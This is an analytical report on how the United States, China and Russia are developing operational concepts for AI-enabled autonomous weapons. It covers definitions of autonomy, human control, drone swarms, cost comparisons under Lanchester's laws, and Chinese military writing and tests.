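# Great-power competition and the spread of AI-based autonomous warfare concepts

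## What is an operational concept, and what does foundational AI add to it?

The United States, China and Russia are each working out how to fight with weapons that software steers, coordinates and in some cases aims, including attack drones, uncrewed boats and missiles. The software ranges from programs that recognise a tank in a camera image to systems that help a headquarters choose what to strike. Parts of this are decades old. The US Navy has had shipboard guns that detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any sailor could since the 1980s. More recently, much of the software has come from civilian industry, and some of it fits on a drone cheap enough to lose, so armed forces can build whole plans around it.

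The great powers in this report are the United States, China and Russia. *Strategic Competition for Emerging Military Technologies* (Raska, 2020) names the United States, China and, to a lesser degree, Russia as the major military powers competing for global supremacy. Israel, Turkey and Ukraine build and use many of the autonomous weapons, sometimes before the great powers do, but they are not part of that competition.

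An operational concept, or concept of operations, is a military's plan for using its forces and weapons together to achieve an aim. A concept for using drones, for example, might start with sending several hundred cheap ones ahead of the crewed aircraft so that the enemy uses up its missiles on them. To complete the concept, planners would have to decide who gives the drones their orders, what happens when the radio link fails, and what the crewed aircraft do next.

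The fall of France in 1940 is the usual example of why operational concepts matter. France had at least as many tanks as Germany, and its best models had thicker armour and heavier guns than most German tanks. But the French army spread a large share of its tanks among the infantry to support soldiers advancing on foot, and many of those tanks had no radio. The German army concentrated its tanks in armoured divisions with motorised infantry, engineers and artillery, gave them radios, and used aircraft to bomb ahead of them. Those divisions came through the wooded hills of the Ardennes, where the French line was weak, crossed the river Meuse and reached the Channel coast on 20 May. That cut off the best Allied forces, which had moved north into Belgium. France signed an armistice on 22 June.

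Historians still argue about how much of this was settled doctrine and how much was a gamble on one route that succeeded by luck. The word "blitzkrieg" probably makes it sound more planned than it was. Either way, how the two armies used their tanks explains the outcome, since anyone comparing only the number of tanks would have predicted a different one.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz draws the same lesson from decades of research on military innovation. His example in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) is the aircraft carrier. Britain's navy invented the carrier in 1918 and saw it as a way to carry spotter planes for battleships, which it did better than any other navy. The Japanese and US navies turned the carrier into a mobile airfield, and Britain fell behind.

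Operational concepts also take time to put into practice. Raska describes a path from speculation through experiment to implementation, and the signs of implementation are new formations, rewritten doctrine, budgets, career paths and exercises. Some of these signs are now visible in the United States. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November sets October 2027 as the target date for the new command to begin operating.

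### Foundational AI

Foundational AI means general-purpose AI capabilities, such as machine vision, navigation, planning and language models, that a military can adapt to many uses. Horowitz compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, and contrasts it with stealth technology, which has a fundamentally military purpose. Electricity is not itself a weapon, but almost all weapons depend on it in some way.

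Machine vision is an example of a capability that spreads across many weapons. A developer trains a neural network on labelled pictures until it can locate a vehicle or ship in a new picture and score how good the match is. The finished model can be small enough to run on a chip inside a drone, where it keeps a chosen truck centred in the frame while the drone dives. The same kind of model on a server can sort through surveillance video that analysts have no time to watch. The US military started Project Maven to do that with drone footage, and Horowitz points out that software performs the same underlying task when it tags holiday photographs.

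So far there is little reason to put a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, inside a weapon. In the Council on Foreign Relations article *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (October 2026), Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University, explain that software running on a weapon needs a narrow, well-bounded function, and that a model that can do almost anything would require far more testing to show that the weapon works. Language models fit more naturally in headquarters. The company Scale AI has described "agentic warfare", in which AI agents combine incoming data and propose courses of action to commanders. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* told agencies to make the most advanced commercial models broadly available to national security staff.

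A civilian company that supplies AI to a military may want to limit how it is used. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic in February and March 2026, after the company refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The White House memorandum then directed agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially alter it without approval.

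AI mostly loosens limits that planners used to treat as fixed. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the present limits. A typical Ukrainian or Russian mission needs three to six people to get one small piloted drone to one target, and most such drones are lost if jamming, terrain or distance breaks the radio link. Software on the drone can keep it going after the link breaks. A second layer of software, above the drones, can merge sensor reports, assign tasks and keep hundreds of aircraft out of each other's way. With both layers working, a commander could plan an attack that would otherwise need more pilots and more working radios than any army has. Planners want this capability, but how far anyone has got toward it is a separate question.

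### When is a weapon autonomous?

The most quoted definition of an autonomous weapon is in *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons. It covers any weapon that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further action by an operator. The main test is whether the weapon selects its own targets. Its range, its speed and whether it uses AI make no difference. A missile that navigates itself for a thousand miles is not an autonomous weapon under this definition if a person chose its target. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s, arguably qualifies because it finds and attacks radar transmitters that no operator has picked out.

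The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023, leaving the definition almost unchanged. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the word "human" had been removed from before "operator", but the new text defines an operator as a person, so the change seems smaller than it sounds. A larger change may follow from the White House memorandum of 5 June 2026, which ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline fell in early September, so the 2023 wording, on which most of the debate still rests, may no longer be in force.

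The Department of Defense distinguishes autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A specific target group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. Operator-supervised weapons, which select targets themselves while a person watches and can stop them, still count as autonomous.

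Outside the Pentagon, people more often ask whether a human is "in the loop", meaning a person must approve each attack, or "on the loop", meaning a person watches and can stop it. Tan's July 2026 Just Security article, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, matches "in the loop" to semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to operator-supervised ones. The match is only rough, and it has encouraged a false belief about US policy. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained before the 2023 revision that the directive neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop, a phrase that appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy. The directive's standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and nobody has formally defined "appropriate".

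Horowitz and Kahn would start by asking how autonomous a weapon is, rather than whether it is autonomous. By this they mean how much discretion it has in selecting and engaging targets, which depends partly on the technology and partly on how people choose to use it. They object that the same few terms now cover anything from a cruise missile that can navigate without GPS to a machine out of *The Terminator*. They blame this for part of the quarrel between the Pentagon and Anthropic, since the company's "fully autonomous weapons" and the Pentagon's "autonomous weapon systems" did not mean the same thing. Horowitz was the official in charge of the directive when the Pentagon began revising it.

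Their description seems right, but it works less well as a rule, because a rule needs a cutoff. The Pentagon uses its definition to decide which weapons need approval from senior officials, and calling a weapon "fairly autonomous" would not settle whether it does. Diplomats have had the same problem for a decade. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reported in March that international forums had no agreed definition, and the UN expert group in Geneva has since agreed on how to characterise such weapons but not on how to define them.

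A sharper disagreement concerns what counts as the weapon. Horowitz and Kahn separate the use of a weapon from the targeting process that comes before it. They place decision-support systems, which propose targets for a person to approve, in the targeting process, so these systems are not weapons. Bondar and Mande want the definition to cover any software that can select targets and direct weapons onto them without a person stepping in, even if the software runs only on a server. As long as a person really decides on each target, the software is not a weapon under either definition. The two positions differ if that approval disappears or becomes a formality, because the software then chooses the target. An inspector who looked only at the drone would miss this, since the drone just flies to the coordinates it receives.

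### Three weapons on the scale

A homing missile sits near the low end of the scale of autonomy. The operator picks a target and fires, and the seeker in the missile's nose guides it to the target. The Department of Defense counts such missiles as semi-autonomous because the operator chooses the target before launch, even though nobody approves anything afterwards. Missiles that lock on only after launch count as semi-autonomous if crews fire them in a way that makes it as likely as possible that the seeker will have only the chosen targets in view when it switches on. The same missile would therefore seem to rank higher on the scale if a crew fired it towards a stretch of sea in the hope of finding any ship, even with no change to its hardware.

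A drone with terminal guidance, meaning software that steers it over the last stretch to a target, is similar to a missile. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could pursue a selected target after losing their data link, but according to Tan, people still flew them most of the way and gave up control only for the final dive. If a person selected the target, the software takes over some of the flying but not the choice of target.

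A swarm, a group of drones that coordinate with one another, could fall almost anywhere on the scale, because coordination alone does not make a weapon autonomous. If an officer sends the swarm against one particular tank formation, it is semi-autonomous. If the order is to destroy any tank of a given model inside a defined area, it is autonomous, because a type of tank is not a specific target group. Tan raises a case in between. Aerial reconnaissance spots a formation, and a brigade launches the swarm at it twenty minutes later. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, as tanks under attack can be expected to do. The definition does not make clear whether the drones may then search for them one at a time.

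The same machine can also fall at several points on the scale. Anduril, an American arms company, makes a drone called the Altius that can carry out the whole attack sequence by itself. The company has marketed it with an operator on the loop, but in a 2023 interview its chief executive described an operator who makes the final decision on each target, which puts a person in the loop. Tan concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on the decision to let it act alone. This supports Horowitz and Kahn, and it makes compliance harder to check by examining hardware.

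The V2U, a Russian attack drone, shows how much of the argument over autonomy is about definitions. Ukrainian intelligence calls it autonomous, and it can reportedly select and attack targets with no operator. Bondar and Mande call it fully autonomous, but they also write that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end" autonomy on a drone. These claims are compatible only because they reserve the latter term for a drone that receives a goal, plans its own route, finds the target and chooses how to strike it.

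### What people mean by a dangerous concept

Those who call such a concept dangerous usually point to its speed, scale, unpredictability or weak human control. Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, written to advise charitable donors, lists faster decisions and growing complexity among the ways such systems might raise the risk of a great-power war.

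Speed is a worry because an exchange of fire could move faster than people can think about it. The Patriot air-defence system could already react faster than a person in the 1980s, but it shoots at incoming threats. The same speed raises different concerns in a plan for attacking another country's forces. Scale means that a few people can activate a very large number of weapons, and also that one software fault may be present in every copy.

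Unpredictability has many sources. The Department of Defense lists coding errors, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations among the causes of failure, and in a war between great powers each side's systems would also face enemy systems they could not have been tested against. Human control can be weak because no person is involved at the moment of attack, or because a person with full authority to refuse approves whatever the system recommends. Psychologists call this tendency to defer to a machine automation bias, and neither the Pentagon's categories nor the "in the loop" terminology would capture it.

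## Why would rival powers hand more of the fighting to machines?

Writers in China's armed forces and arms industry have been fairly open about what they hope to gain from uncrewed weapons. *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (Ditter 2025), a study for the American research organisation CNA, surveys their writing from 2020 to 2024. The Chinese writers list four advantages that other countries' forces have found in drones: fewer soldiers have to go on the most dangerous missions, small and medium drones are cheap to produce, operators are easier to train, and weaker militaries gain a way to fight stronger ones.

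Any military would like cheaper weapons and fewer dead. But autonomous weapons also help weaker militaries, which is a problem for China. In a war over Taiwan, China would have by far the larger forces, and Taiwan could send cheap drones against Chinese landing ships. Chinese writers treat drone swarms as a threat to their own navy and study jamming, camouflage and microwave weapons to stop them.

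Russia's reasons have more to do with shortage. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (2026) attributes the steady improvement of the Lancet, a Russian attack drone, to scarcity, though it concedes that scarcity does not always have this effect. The manufacturer has added better antennas, stronger warheads and clearer video. An export version flies for 50 minutes, twice as long as before, and a companion reconnaissance drone now uses machine vision to detect, identify and track targets automatically.

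American writers put more weight on speed, which is not on the Chinese list. All three powers also fear falling behind a rival's programme, and that fear gives even a military that doubts the other benefits a reason to hand more of the fighting to machines.

### Lives and crews

When an uncrewed aircraft goes down, no crew members are killed or captured, and no rescue team has to enter enemy territory. That matters to any government that has to explain its losses, and it may also make a war easier to start.

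The number of soldiers' lives that drones save is easy to overstate. Ditter cites an article in the Chinese journal *Tank and Armored Vehicles* that credits drones with letting Azerbaijan hit Armenian ground targets in 2020 with "zero casualties". That can be true only of the drone operators. By Azerbaijan's own count, about 2,900 of its soldiers died in the six-week war, because infantry still had to take ground in the mountains.

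Protecting the crew does not require autonomy either, because a pilot can steer a drone from a bunker. But this works only until jamming cuts the radio link, as Scharre notes in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

Software's clearest advantage over people is in training. Once software can fly one aircraft, an air force can copy it to a thousand more for almost nothing. A fighter pilot needs years of training, so an air force can lose pilots faster than it replaces them. When Japan's navy fought in the Philippine Sea in June 1944, it still had plenty of aircraft, but most of its experienced aircrew were dead. It lost hundreds of aircraft in two days, many of them flown by novices.

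Small piloted drones offer only part of that benefit. One of the Chinese authors wrote in 2023 that their operators need little or no training. But CSIS counts three to six people per mission, so an army that wanted a thousand such drones in the air at once would still need several thousand people.

### Faster reaction

The case for speed is strongest in defence. A warship's radar cannot detect a sea-skimming missile until it comes over the horizon, perhaps 25 to 30 kilometres away. At just under the speed of sound, the missile arrives about ninety seconds later. An officer might be able to deal with one missile in that time. If twenty come from several directions, the crew has little choice but to let a computer assign the interceptors.

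This reasoning is much older than the current enthusiasm for AI. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration's Strategic Defense Initiative set out to build a system that would shoot down ballistic missiles. The political scientist Jon Lindsay recounts in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) that the initiative's supporters justified automation because the system would have to decide so quickly.

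Petraeus and Flanagan (2026), in *The Autonomous Battlefield*, extend the argument to most of the battlefield. They write that machines in eastern Ukraine increasingly carry out missions at speeds no human can match. They expect autonomous units the size of a platoon or even a battalion to coordinate without human intervention.

Faster approval helps less in many attacks, though, because another step takes most of the time, a point often overlooked in discussions of machine speed. If a drone takes forty minutes to reach its target, an army gains little by saving the thirty seconds an officer would have taken to approve the strike. Those thirty seconds matter if the target is about to move or shoot, or if there are far more targets than officers.

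### More force for the money

Cheap drones have sharply lowered the price of a hit. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Davis, 2025) compares them with the Javelin, the US Army's guided anti-tank missile. The price of one Javelin would buy more than 130 FPV drones, small attack drones that a pilot steers through an onboard camera. If one in ten reached its target, the drones would score 13 hits for the price of one missile. The comparison somewhat understates the cost of using drones because it leaves out the cost of their pilots.

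Defenders face the same problem in reverse. According to Military Strategy Magazine, US Navy destroyers in the Red Sea have fired $2 million interceptors at drones launched by Yemen's Houthi movement and worth a few thousand dollars each. A navy will pay that to protect a ship worth a thousand times as much, but it is in trouble when the interceptors run out.

None of this requires autonomy, because people can steer cheap drones and mostly do. Software saves more money when it replaces the crew of a larger machine. Burdette and colleagues (2026) argue this about fighter aircraft in a RAND Corporation report, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*. According to their figures, reported in ScienceBlog's *Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, the J-20, a crewed Chinese stealth fighter, costs an estimated 4.7 times as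 much as would a robotic fighter roughly similar to the XQ-58 Valkyrie, an experimental American drone. The robotic fighter needs no ejection seat, life support or cockpit. An air force could also store it for years like a missile and test it occasionally, whereas a crewed fighter has to fly regularly to keep its pilot in practice.

In spring 2024, the US Air Force sharply raised funding for Collaborative Combat Aircraft, cheaper autonomous aircraft that pilots in crewed fighters would command. CSIS's *The Department of Defense's Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* reports that the service hoped to field thousands of them. Strategists call this approach affordable mass, meaning large numbers of weapons cheap enough to lose. Whether it is worth the cost depends on how many of these aircraft it takes to defeat a single more capable one.

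### Lanchester's square law

Burdette and colleagues answer that question with a piece of mathematics from the First World War. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, imagined two forces shooting at each other, with every fighter able to aim at any enemy. Each side then loses fighters at a rate that depends on how many enemies are shooting and how good they are. Write A and B for the numbers on the two sides, and a and b for the rate at which one fighter on each side destroys enemies:

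- B's losses per minute = a × A
- A's losses per minute = b × B

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that a × A² minus b × B² stays constant throughout the battle. If that difference is positive at the start, side A has fighters left when side B has none. A side's fighting strength is therefore the effectiveness of each fighter times the square of the number of fighters.

The RAND example compares the Messerschmitt Me 262, the first jet fighter to see combat, with the propeller-driven American P-51 Mustang. The report puts the jet's advantage in lethality at roughly 9 to 1. Suppose 100 jets meet 300 Mustangs, and each minute a jet has a 9 per cent chance of shooting down a Mustang while a Mustang has a 1 per cent chance of shooting down a jet. In the first minute, the jets destroy about nine Mustangs and the Mustangs destroy about three jets. Both sides have lost 3 per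 cent, so the Mustangs still outnumber the jets three to one, and the next minute goes the same way. Having three times as many aircraft exactly offsets the jets' ninefold advantage in lethality. The larger force gains twice, because it fires more shots and the enemy has to spread its own shots over more aircraft.

A cheaper force that outnumbers a superior one by more than three to one should then win. The report's modern case sets 950 cheap aircraft against 300 superior ones, each with the same 9-to-1 edge. The superior side has a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the cheap side has 950², or 902,500. The cheap side therefore wins, with about 304 aircraft left (the square root of the 92,500 difference). It loses about 646 aircraft to destroy 300.

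If the superior aircraft cost as much as J-20s, and 4.7 times as much as the cheap ones, then the 950 cheap ones cost about as much as 202 superior aircraft, and the winner would have spent roughly a third less than the loser. Burdette and colleagues see this possibility as new, because in the past a side that relied on numbers usually had to spend more in total to make up for its poorer equipment.

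They also treat 9 to 1 as about the largest edge anyone could expect against a sophisticated opponent, though RAND has used larger ones. The Strategist's *Geek of the week* discusses an earlier analysis in which American aircraft had a 27-to-1 advantage over Chinese ones and the larger Chinese force still prevailed. Under the square law, China would have needed about 5.2 times as many aircraft (the square root of 27) to offset that advantage.

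### Testing the result

Lanchester also had a linear law, under which strength is effectiveness times numbers, not numbers squared. Under this law, the 300 superior aircraft have a strength of 2,700 against 950 and win with about 194 left.

The linear law fits a series of duels, such as a fight in a narrow pass where the extra men must wait their turn. It also fits unaimed fire, such as shelling a wood without seeing who is in it, because more shells hit someone when the force in the wood is larger. The square law applies when fire is aimed, everyone is in range of everyone else, and survivors switch at once to a new target. ScienceBlog mixes the two laws when it describes the superior jets as killing nine enemies for every loss. At a constant nine to one, the jets would destroy 2,700 opponents before the last one fell, so they would beat the 950.

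The economic argument also depends on which law applies. Suppose both sides spend the same amount and the expensive aircraft are nine times as lethal. Under the square law, the cheap side wins if its aircraft cost less than a third as much. Under the linear law, they have to cost less than a ninth as much. RAND estimates that they are 4.7 times cheaper, so the cheap side would win under the square law but lose under the linear law.

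Losses in the Battle of Britain, the Pacific air war and Korea do not follow Lanchester's square law, and they show no tactical advantage from massing aircraft. Pilots in those battles could probably see and engage only a few opponents at a time. A networked force of drones might come closer to Lanchester's assumptions if its software shared every sighting and stopped ten aircraft from shooting at the same target. That is a reason to want coordinated drones rather than just many of them, but nobody has demonstrated this advantage at this scale in a war between equals.

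The equation does not describe how the Mustangs beat the Me 262 either. American pilots often waited near German airfields and attacked the jets during takeoff or landing, when they were slow. The Americans could patrol the airfields because they had so many aircraft, so numbers did matter, but in a way that neither law covers. Germany was also short of fuel and trained pilots, and the jets' engines wore out after a couple of dozen hours.

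Both laws leave out detection, weapon range, retreat and ammunition. If each of the 300 superior aircraft carried six missiles, they would have 1,800 for 950 targets, and more than half would have to hit to destroy every target.

Davis objects that Lanchester's equations assume continuous fire, a stream of bullets and shells that each do a little damage. Missiles and attack drones arrive in salvos, one hit does a great deal of damage, and the defender can shoot some of them down. Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain, worked out separate equations for salvos. In the simplest version, the number of ships lost is the number of well-aimed missiles that get past the defenders, divided by the number of hits it takes to disable one ship.

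A 2022 Chinese article that Ditter cites reports that when eight drones attacked an American destroyer in hundreds of US Naval Postgraduate School simulations, an average of 2.8 got through. If the ship could stop at most 5.2 drones on average, five would usually score no hits, while sixteen would score nearly eleven, almost four times as many as eight drones did.

Numbers therefore also help in salvo combat, but gathering a force in one place makes it easier to destroy. Hughes found that a weaker, dispersed fleet could destroy a stronger one if it fired effectively first. For armies, Davis concludes that troops must stay scattered while enemy drones can find them, and gather only for the short time it takes to seize an objective. The 950 cheap aircraft would be similarly vulnerable if they sat on a handful of airfields when the war started, because a first salvo could destroy many of them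 before Lanchester's arithmetic applied.

*Quality Has a Quality All Its Own*, from CSBA, a Washington think tank that studies defence budgets, argues that superior weapons also cause "virtual attrition", meaning that an enemy loses fighting power without losing aircraft. An enemy that fears a weapon may keep its aircraft further back, send them by longer routes or hold some in reserve as guards. Cheap drones can have this effect too, so the argument does not prove the case for expensive aircraft, but a comparison that counts only losses undervalues them.

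Burdette and colleagues call their assessment preliminary, and they still see a role for sophisticated platforms. A small airframe has trouble carrying a powerful radar, heavy missiles and enough fuel for the distances of the western Pacific. Adding these raises the price, and the case for robotic fighters depends on a low price. If each one cost half as much as a J-20, the money for 300 J-20s would buy only 600 of them, and 300 J-20s with a 9-to-1 edge would win under either law. The report's warning against loading robotic aircraft with expensive features may be more useful than its 950-aircraft example.

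### The case for keeping people

Saving money and crews does not help an army whose weapons fail. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel of the Strategic Defense Initiative because he thought its software could not be trusted. Engineers writing fire-control software, he argued, have to make assumptions about enemy weapons, which the enemy can change on the day of battle. Nobody can test the system under realistic conditions beforehand. Military software becomes reliable because people repair it in the field, and Parnas noted that programmers flew out to Navy ships by helicopter to do so. A missile defence system that had to win a war in 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs. These objections, which Lindsay revives, had little to do with the computers of the day.

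Lindsay adds that commercial AI succeeds with plentiful data, many chances to train and stable rules, while war offers little of these. He jokes that war at machine speed will always be ten years away, but the joke and some of his argument are now dated. In a long war, developers get both data and time for repairs. Davis quotes a Ukrainian developer, Oleksandr Dmitriev, who expects something "supernatural" from a model trained on two million hours of drone video. But that video shows Russian vehicles in Ukrainian fields, so a navy would still know little about how its software would perform against a modern enemy fleet in the first hours of a war. This is close to the situation Parnas described.

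Chinese military writers also have doubts. Specialists at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences wrote in 2024 that uncrewed platforms were not yet ready to replace most soldiers on the battlefield. Senior Colonel Wu Minwen, a professor at a PLA university who is enthusiastic about swarms, warned that an opponent might decipher the algorithms that control them. Ditter reports that Wu proposed using different encryption for different parts of a swarm.

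Commanders also want to keep control for reasons that better engineering would only partly remove. They answer for what their forces do, and a weapon that attacks at the wrong moment can give away a plan or hit a neutral ship. Governments want to be able to order a halt. *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that people can trust machines too little as well as too much. A commander who distrusts a system won't use it, so the military never gets the speed and endurance it paid for.

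Research on optimism is another reason for caution about the promised benefits. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (2026) attributes optimism to habits of mind, the US military's "can-do" culture and programme managers who exaggerate to win funding. The article finds that people overestimate what a new technology will do in the short term and underestimate what it will do in the long term. This is a reason to doubt promises of a robotic air force in three years, but three disappointing years would not prove that it will never come.

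*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) disputes the idea that machines will replace people in war. According to a summary by Georgia Tech, where Lindsay works, the argument starts by dividing a decision into four parts: data about the situation, a prediction of what the data means, a judgment about what to do in light of goals and values, and the action. Machine learning makes prediction easier. This makes the things used with prediction more valuable, just as cheaper bread increases demand for butter, an example Lindsay uses elsewhere. On this view, people in war become more important because good data and clear judgment are worth more.

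Suppose a model predicts an 80 per cent chance that a vehicle beside a clinic is an enemy missile launcher. If the commander thinks hitting a civilian vehicle would be exactly as bad as letting a launcher escape, any figure above 50 per cent justifies firing. If the commander thinks it would be nine times as bad, the figure has to be above 90 per cent, so the commander should hold fire. More pictures of launchers would improve the prediction, but someone would still have to decide how to weigh the two mistakes.

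People can sometimes make the judgment in advance and write it into the weapon's instructions. There is little to weigh when a missile is heading for a warship over open sea, which is probably why navies automated that decision decades ago. It is much harder to write instructions for the vehicle beside the clinic, where the right answer may depend on what the launcher threatens that day. AI can also do far more planning now than it could in 2022, so some of the work that Goldfarb and Lindsay reserved for people may pass to software. People would still have to decide what the war is for and what risks are worth taking to win it.

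Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect militaries that adopt AI to become more complex, because they will need people to supply data and make judgments. They expect enemies to attack both the data and the judgments. An air force that did away with pilots might have to hire and protect analysts, engineers and lawyers, which would reduce its savings. The figure of 4.7 compares only the prices of two aircraft and leaves out the cost of these people.

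## How would swarms and other cheap mass be used in a great-power war?

Lanchester's arithmetic favours a cheap force only if its members do not waste their shots on the same targets. Suppose 500 drones attack 500 vehicles, and each drone independently picks a vehicle at random. Some vehicles will attract two or three drones, and about 184 will attract none. If the drones can divide the vehicles among themselves first, each vehicle gets one. Drones in a swarm can do this, but those in a mass launch take off together and then act alone.

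### How a swarm works

Bates and Quick (2025), in *Drones Aren’t Swarming Yet — But They Could*, use a similar battle to explain why they think nobody has a real swarm yet. On the Blue side, one operator directs 500 drones through pre-scripted formations, and each drone attacks a nearby enemy. On the Red side, 500 drones keep a shared picture of the battle and assign targets one to one. Bates and Quick count only the Red drones as a swarm, and they also exclude light shows, groups that follow a leader drone, and a hundred drones under one person's control. Bates runs a company that licenses coordination software, so a strict definition helps his business, and most militaries use the word more loosely. But the distinction matters in combat, because an enemy could cripple the Blue drones by destroying or jamming a single controller.

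In a typical design, each drone transmits a small amount of information, such as its position, its remaining fuel, what its sensors have detected and which task it has taken. Software on every drone merges these messages into a common picture. One well-known way to divide the tasks resembles an auction. Each drone scores how well placed it is to do a job and transmits that score, and the drone with the best score takes the job. If that drone stops transmitting, the others bid for the job again.

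Messages between drones can arrive late or not at all, so two drones may each calculate that they have won the same target. Engineers who run large data centres have dealt with a version of this problem for years, since they have to keep many computers in agreement while some of them fail. Bates and Quick argue that better AI on each drone would not solve the drones' problem, because very capable drones with different information about the battle would still attack the same truck.

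A swarm's operator mainly decides which area it searches, what it attacks there, and when it starts and stops. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, describes the human role in one new Chinese system as commanding "desired effects" instead of piloting individual aircraft. A military could still require a person to approve each attack, but that would be slow for a large swarm. At ten seconds per approval, the last of 200 drones would wait 33 minutes.

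Jamming can cut a swarm's link to its operator or the links between its drones. If the drones lose contact with the operator but can still reach one another, they can keep coordinating under their last orders, though nobody can call them off. If they lose contact with one another, each drone has only its own sensors and increasingly outdated information about the others, so the swarm becomes a mass launch of drones that can no longer coordinate.

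Chinese sources disagree about how much blocked communications would hurt a swarm. Engineers from the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC) said on state television in 2026 that their drones could complete a mission together with "zero signal", according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026). A 2023 article in a Chinese artillery journal, which Ditter cites, calls a swarm with blocked communications "limited or even useless". Both claims could be true if the engineers meant only that the drones had no link to their operator. With no signal of any kind, the drones could follow a plan loaded before takeoff, but they could not reassign the work of a drone that had crashed.

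### Chinese plans

Since at least 2020, the PLA has discussed how one command post could direct dozens of drones at once, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026). In 2021, the PLA identified swarms as a field in which it might overtake the United States, even though American drones were better overall.

Much of the Chinese writing that Ditter surveys concerns Taiwan. In 2020, researchers at the National University of Defense Technology, the PLA's main scientific university, divided a landing into three phases and proposed uses for swarms in each. During the crossing, drones spread out around the fleet would monitor enemy positions and sea conditions, and deliver medicine and food. At the beach, small groups of drones would lure Taiwan's radars away from the main attack, jam air defences and strike hidden strongpoints. Once troops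 were ashore, drones would clear obstacles ahead of them, warn of counterattacks and find targets for long-range weapons. The researchers admitted that Chinese work on swarms was still theoretical.

The PLA tried out part of this the following year. In July 2021, state television showed an amphibious brigade using a swarm of small rotary-wing drones at the front of an island-landing exercise. A later article in a Chinese weapons magazine said that some of the drones scouted, some jammed and some made suicide attacks. The broadcast did not give the number of drones.

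Authors from the Chinese navy's Dalian academy predicted in 2023 that drones would become the "killer weapon" against Taiwan. They also made a more modest and plausible proposal, which was to fly a drone overhead to detect missiles still below the horizon of a ship's radar, especially those flying at about ten metres. This job needs a few reliable drones with good radars rather than a swarm.

A blockade would use drones differently. In June 2024, a team led by Chen Huijie, an engineer with the PLA, published simulations of a blockade by uncrewed aircraft and missiles alone, around an unnamed island shaped roughly like Taiwan. Large drones searched from high altitude, and smaller ones flew lower to fill gaps and confirm targets. Other drones attacked, and cruise missiles homed in on radio emissions. The team concluded that a large and varied enough formation could control the island and the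 surrounding sea, and that adding more or better drones beyond that point did not necessarily help. But the simulations assumed that most air-defence missiles could not reach the high-altitude drones. If Taiwan or the United States could shoot those drones down, the smaller ones would have to search much more of the sea.

### What the tests showed

In 2020, Chinese researchers reported that CETC had launched a swarm from a truck that could carry 48 fixed-wing drones, and had dropped others from a helicopter. They called it the first practical test of a fixed-wing swarm for surveillance and precision strike. They listed launching, changing formation, watching the ground and hitting targets among the swarm's capabilities, but not coping with jamming or air defences, so the test is weak evidence of how the drones would perform against an enemy.

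In May 2021, Chinese state television reported on a CETC launcher that could launch up to 200 drones. That figure doesn't measure how many drones can work together. Senior Colonel Wang Mingliang, a professor at the air force's command college, called the test an important step towards a "true swarm", which implies that the PLA did not have one yet.

On 20 January 2026, Chinese state television reported that one soldier could control more than 200 drones developed by the National University of Defense Technology (Morris, Gao and Cheng, 2026, in *PLA Watch*). Software divided the tasks and switched drones between scouting, diversion and attack. The drones were launched from several vehicles, according to 3DTested's *China reveals 200-strong drone swarm*. DroneXL reports that a researcher at the university said the drones had also flown under electromagnetic interference and could plan their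 own routes when jammed.

If the report is accurate, the PLA can greatly reduce the number of pilots it needs, but this doesn't show that one person can supervise 200 attacks. The drones fly themselves, so "control" may mean little more than giving an order and watching a map. The PLA also chose the jamming, and nobody outside the PLA knows how strong it was or how many drones completed their tasks.

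A test in March 2026 involved a system closer to something the PLA might buy. EurAsian Times (2026) reports that one launch vehicle in CETC's Atlas system carries 48 drones and that one command vehicle can control up to 96, less than half the university's figure. The two systems may just differ, but laboratory demonstrations also often outperform the equipment that ordinary soldiers use.

Western tests leave similar gaps. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026) describes a June 2026 test in which Australian, American and British soldiers programmed swarms that picked out targets in woodland on Salisbury Plain in England. Finding targets among trees is hard for software, but no enemy was trying to shoot down the drones.

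### Quantity or pilots?

Some PLA writers now think that cheap drones could replace part of the force that China has spent decades building. *Achieving Victory Through Quantity* (McCauley, 2026) summarises a 17 March 2026 article in *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper. The writers cite Lanchester's square law and argue that large swarms of mass-produced drones could win by numbers. They add that drones do not tire or lose their nerve in a long battle. Their argument depends on keeping the price of drones low, producing many of them and delivering replacements to the units that use them. They still want people to make plans, judge strategy and respond to surprises.

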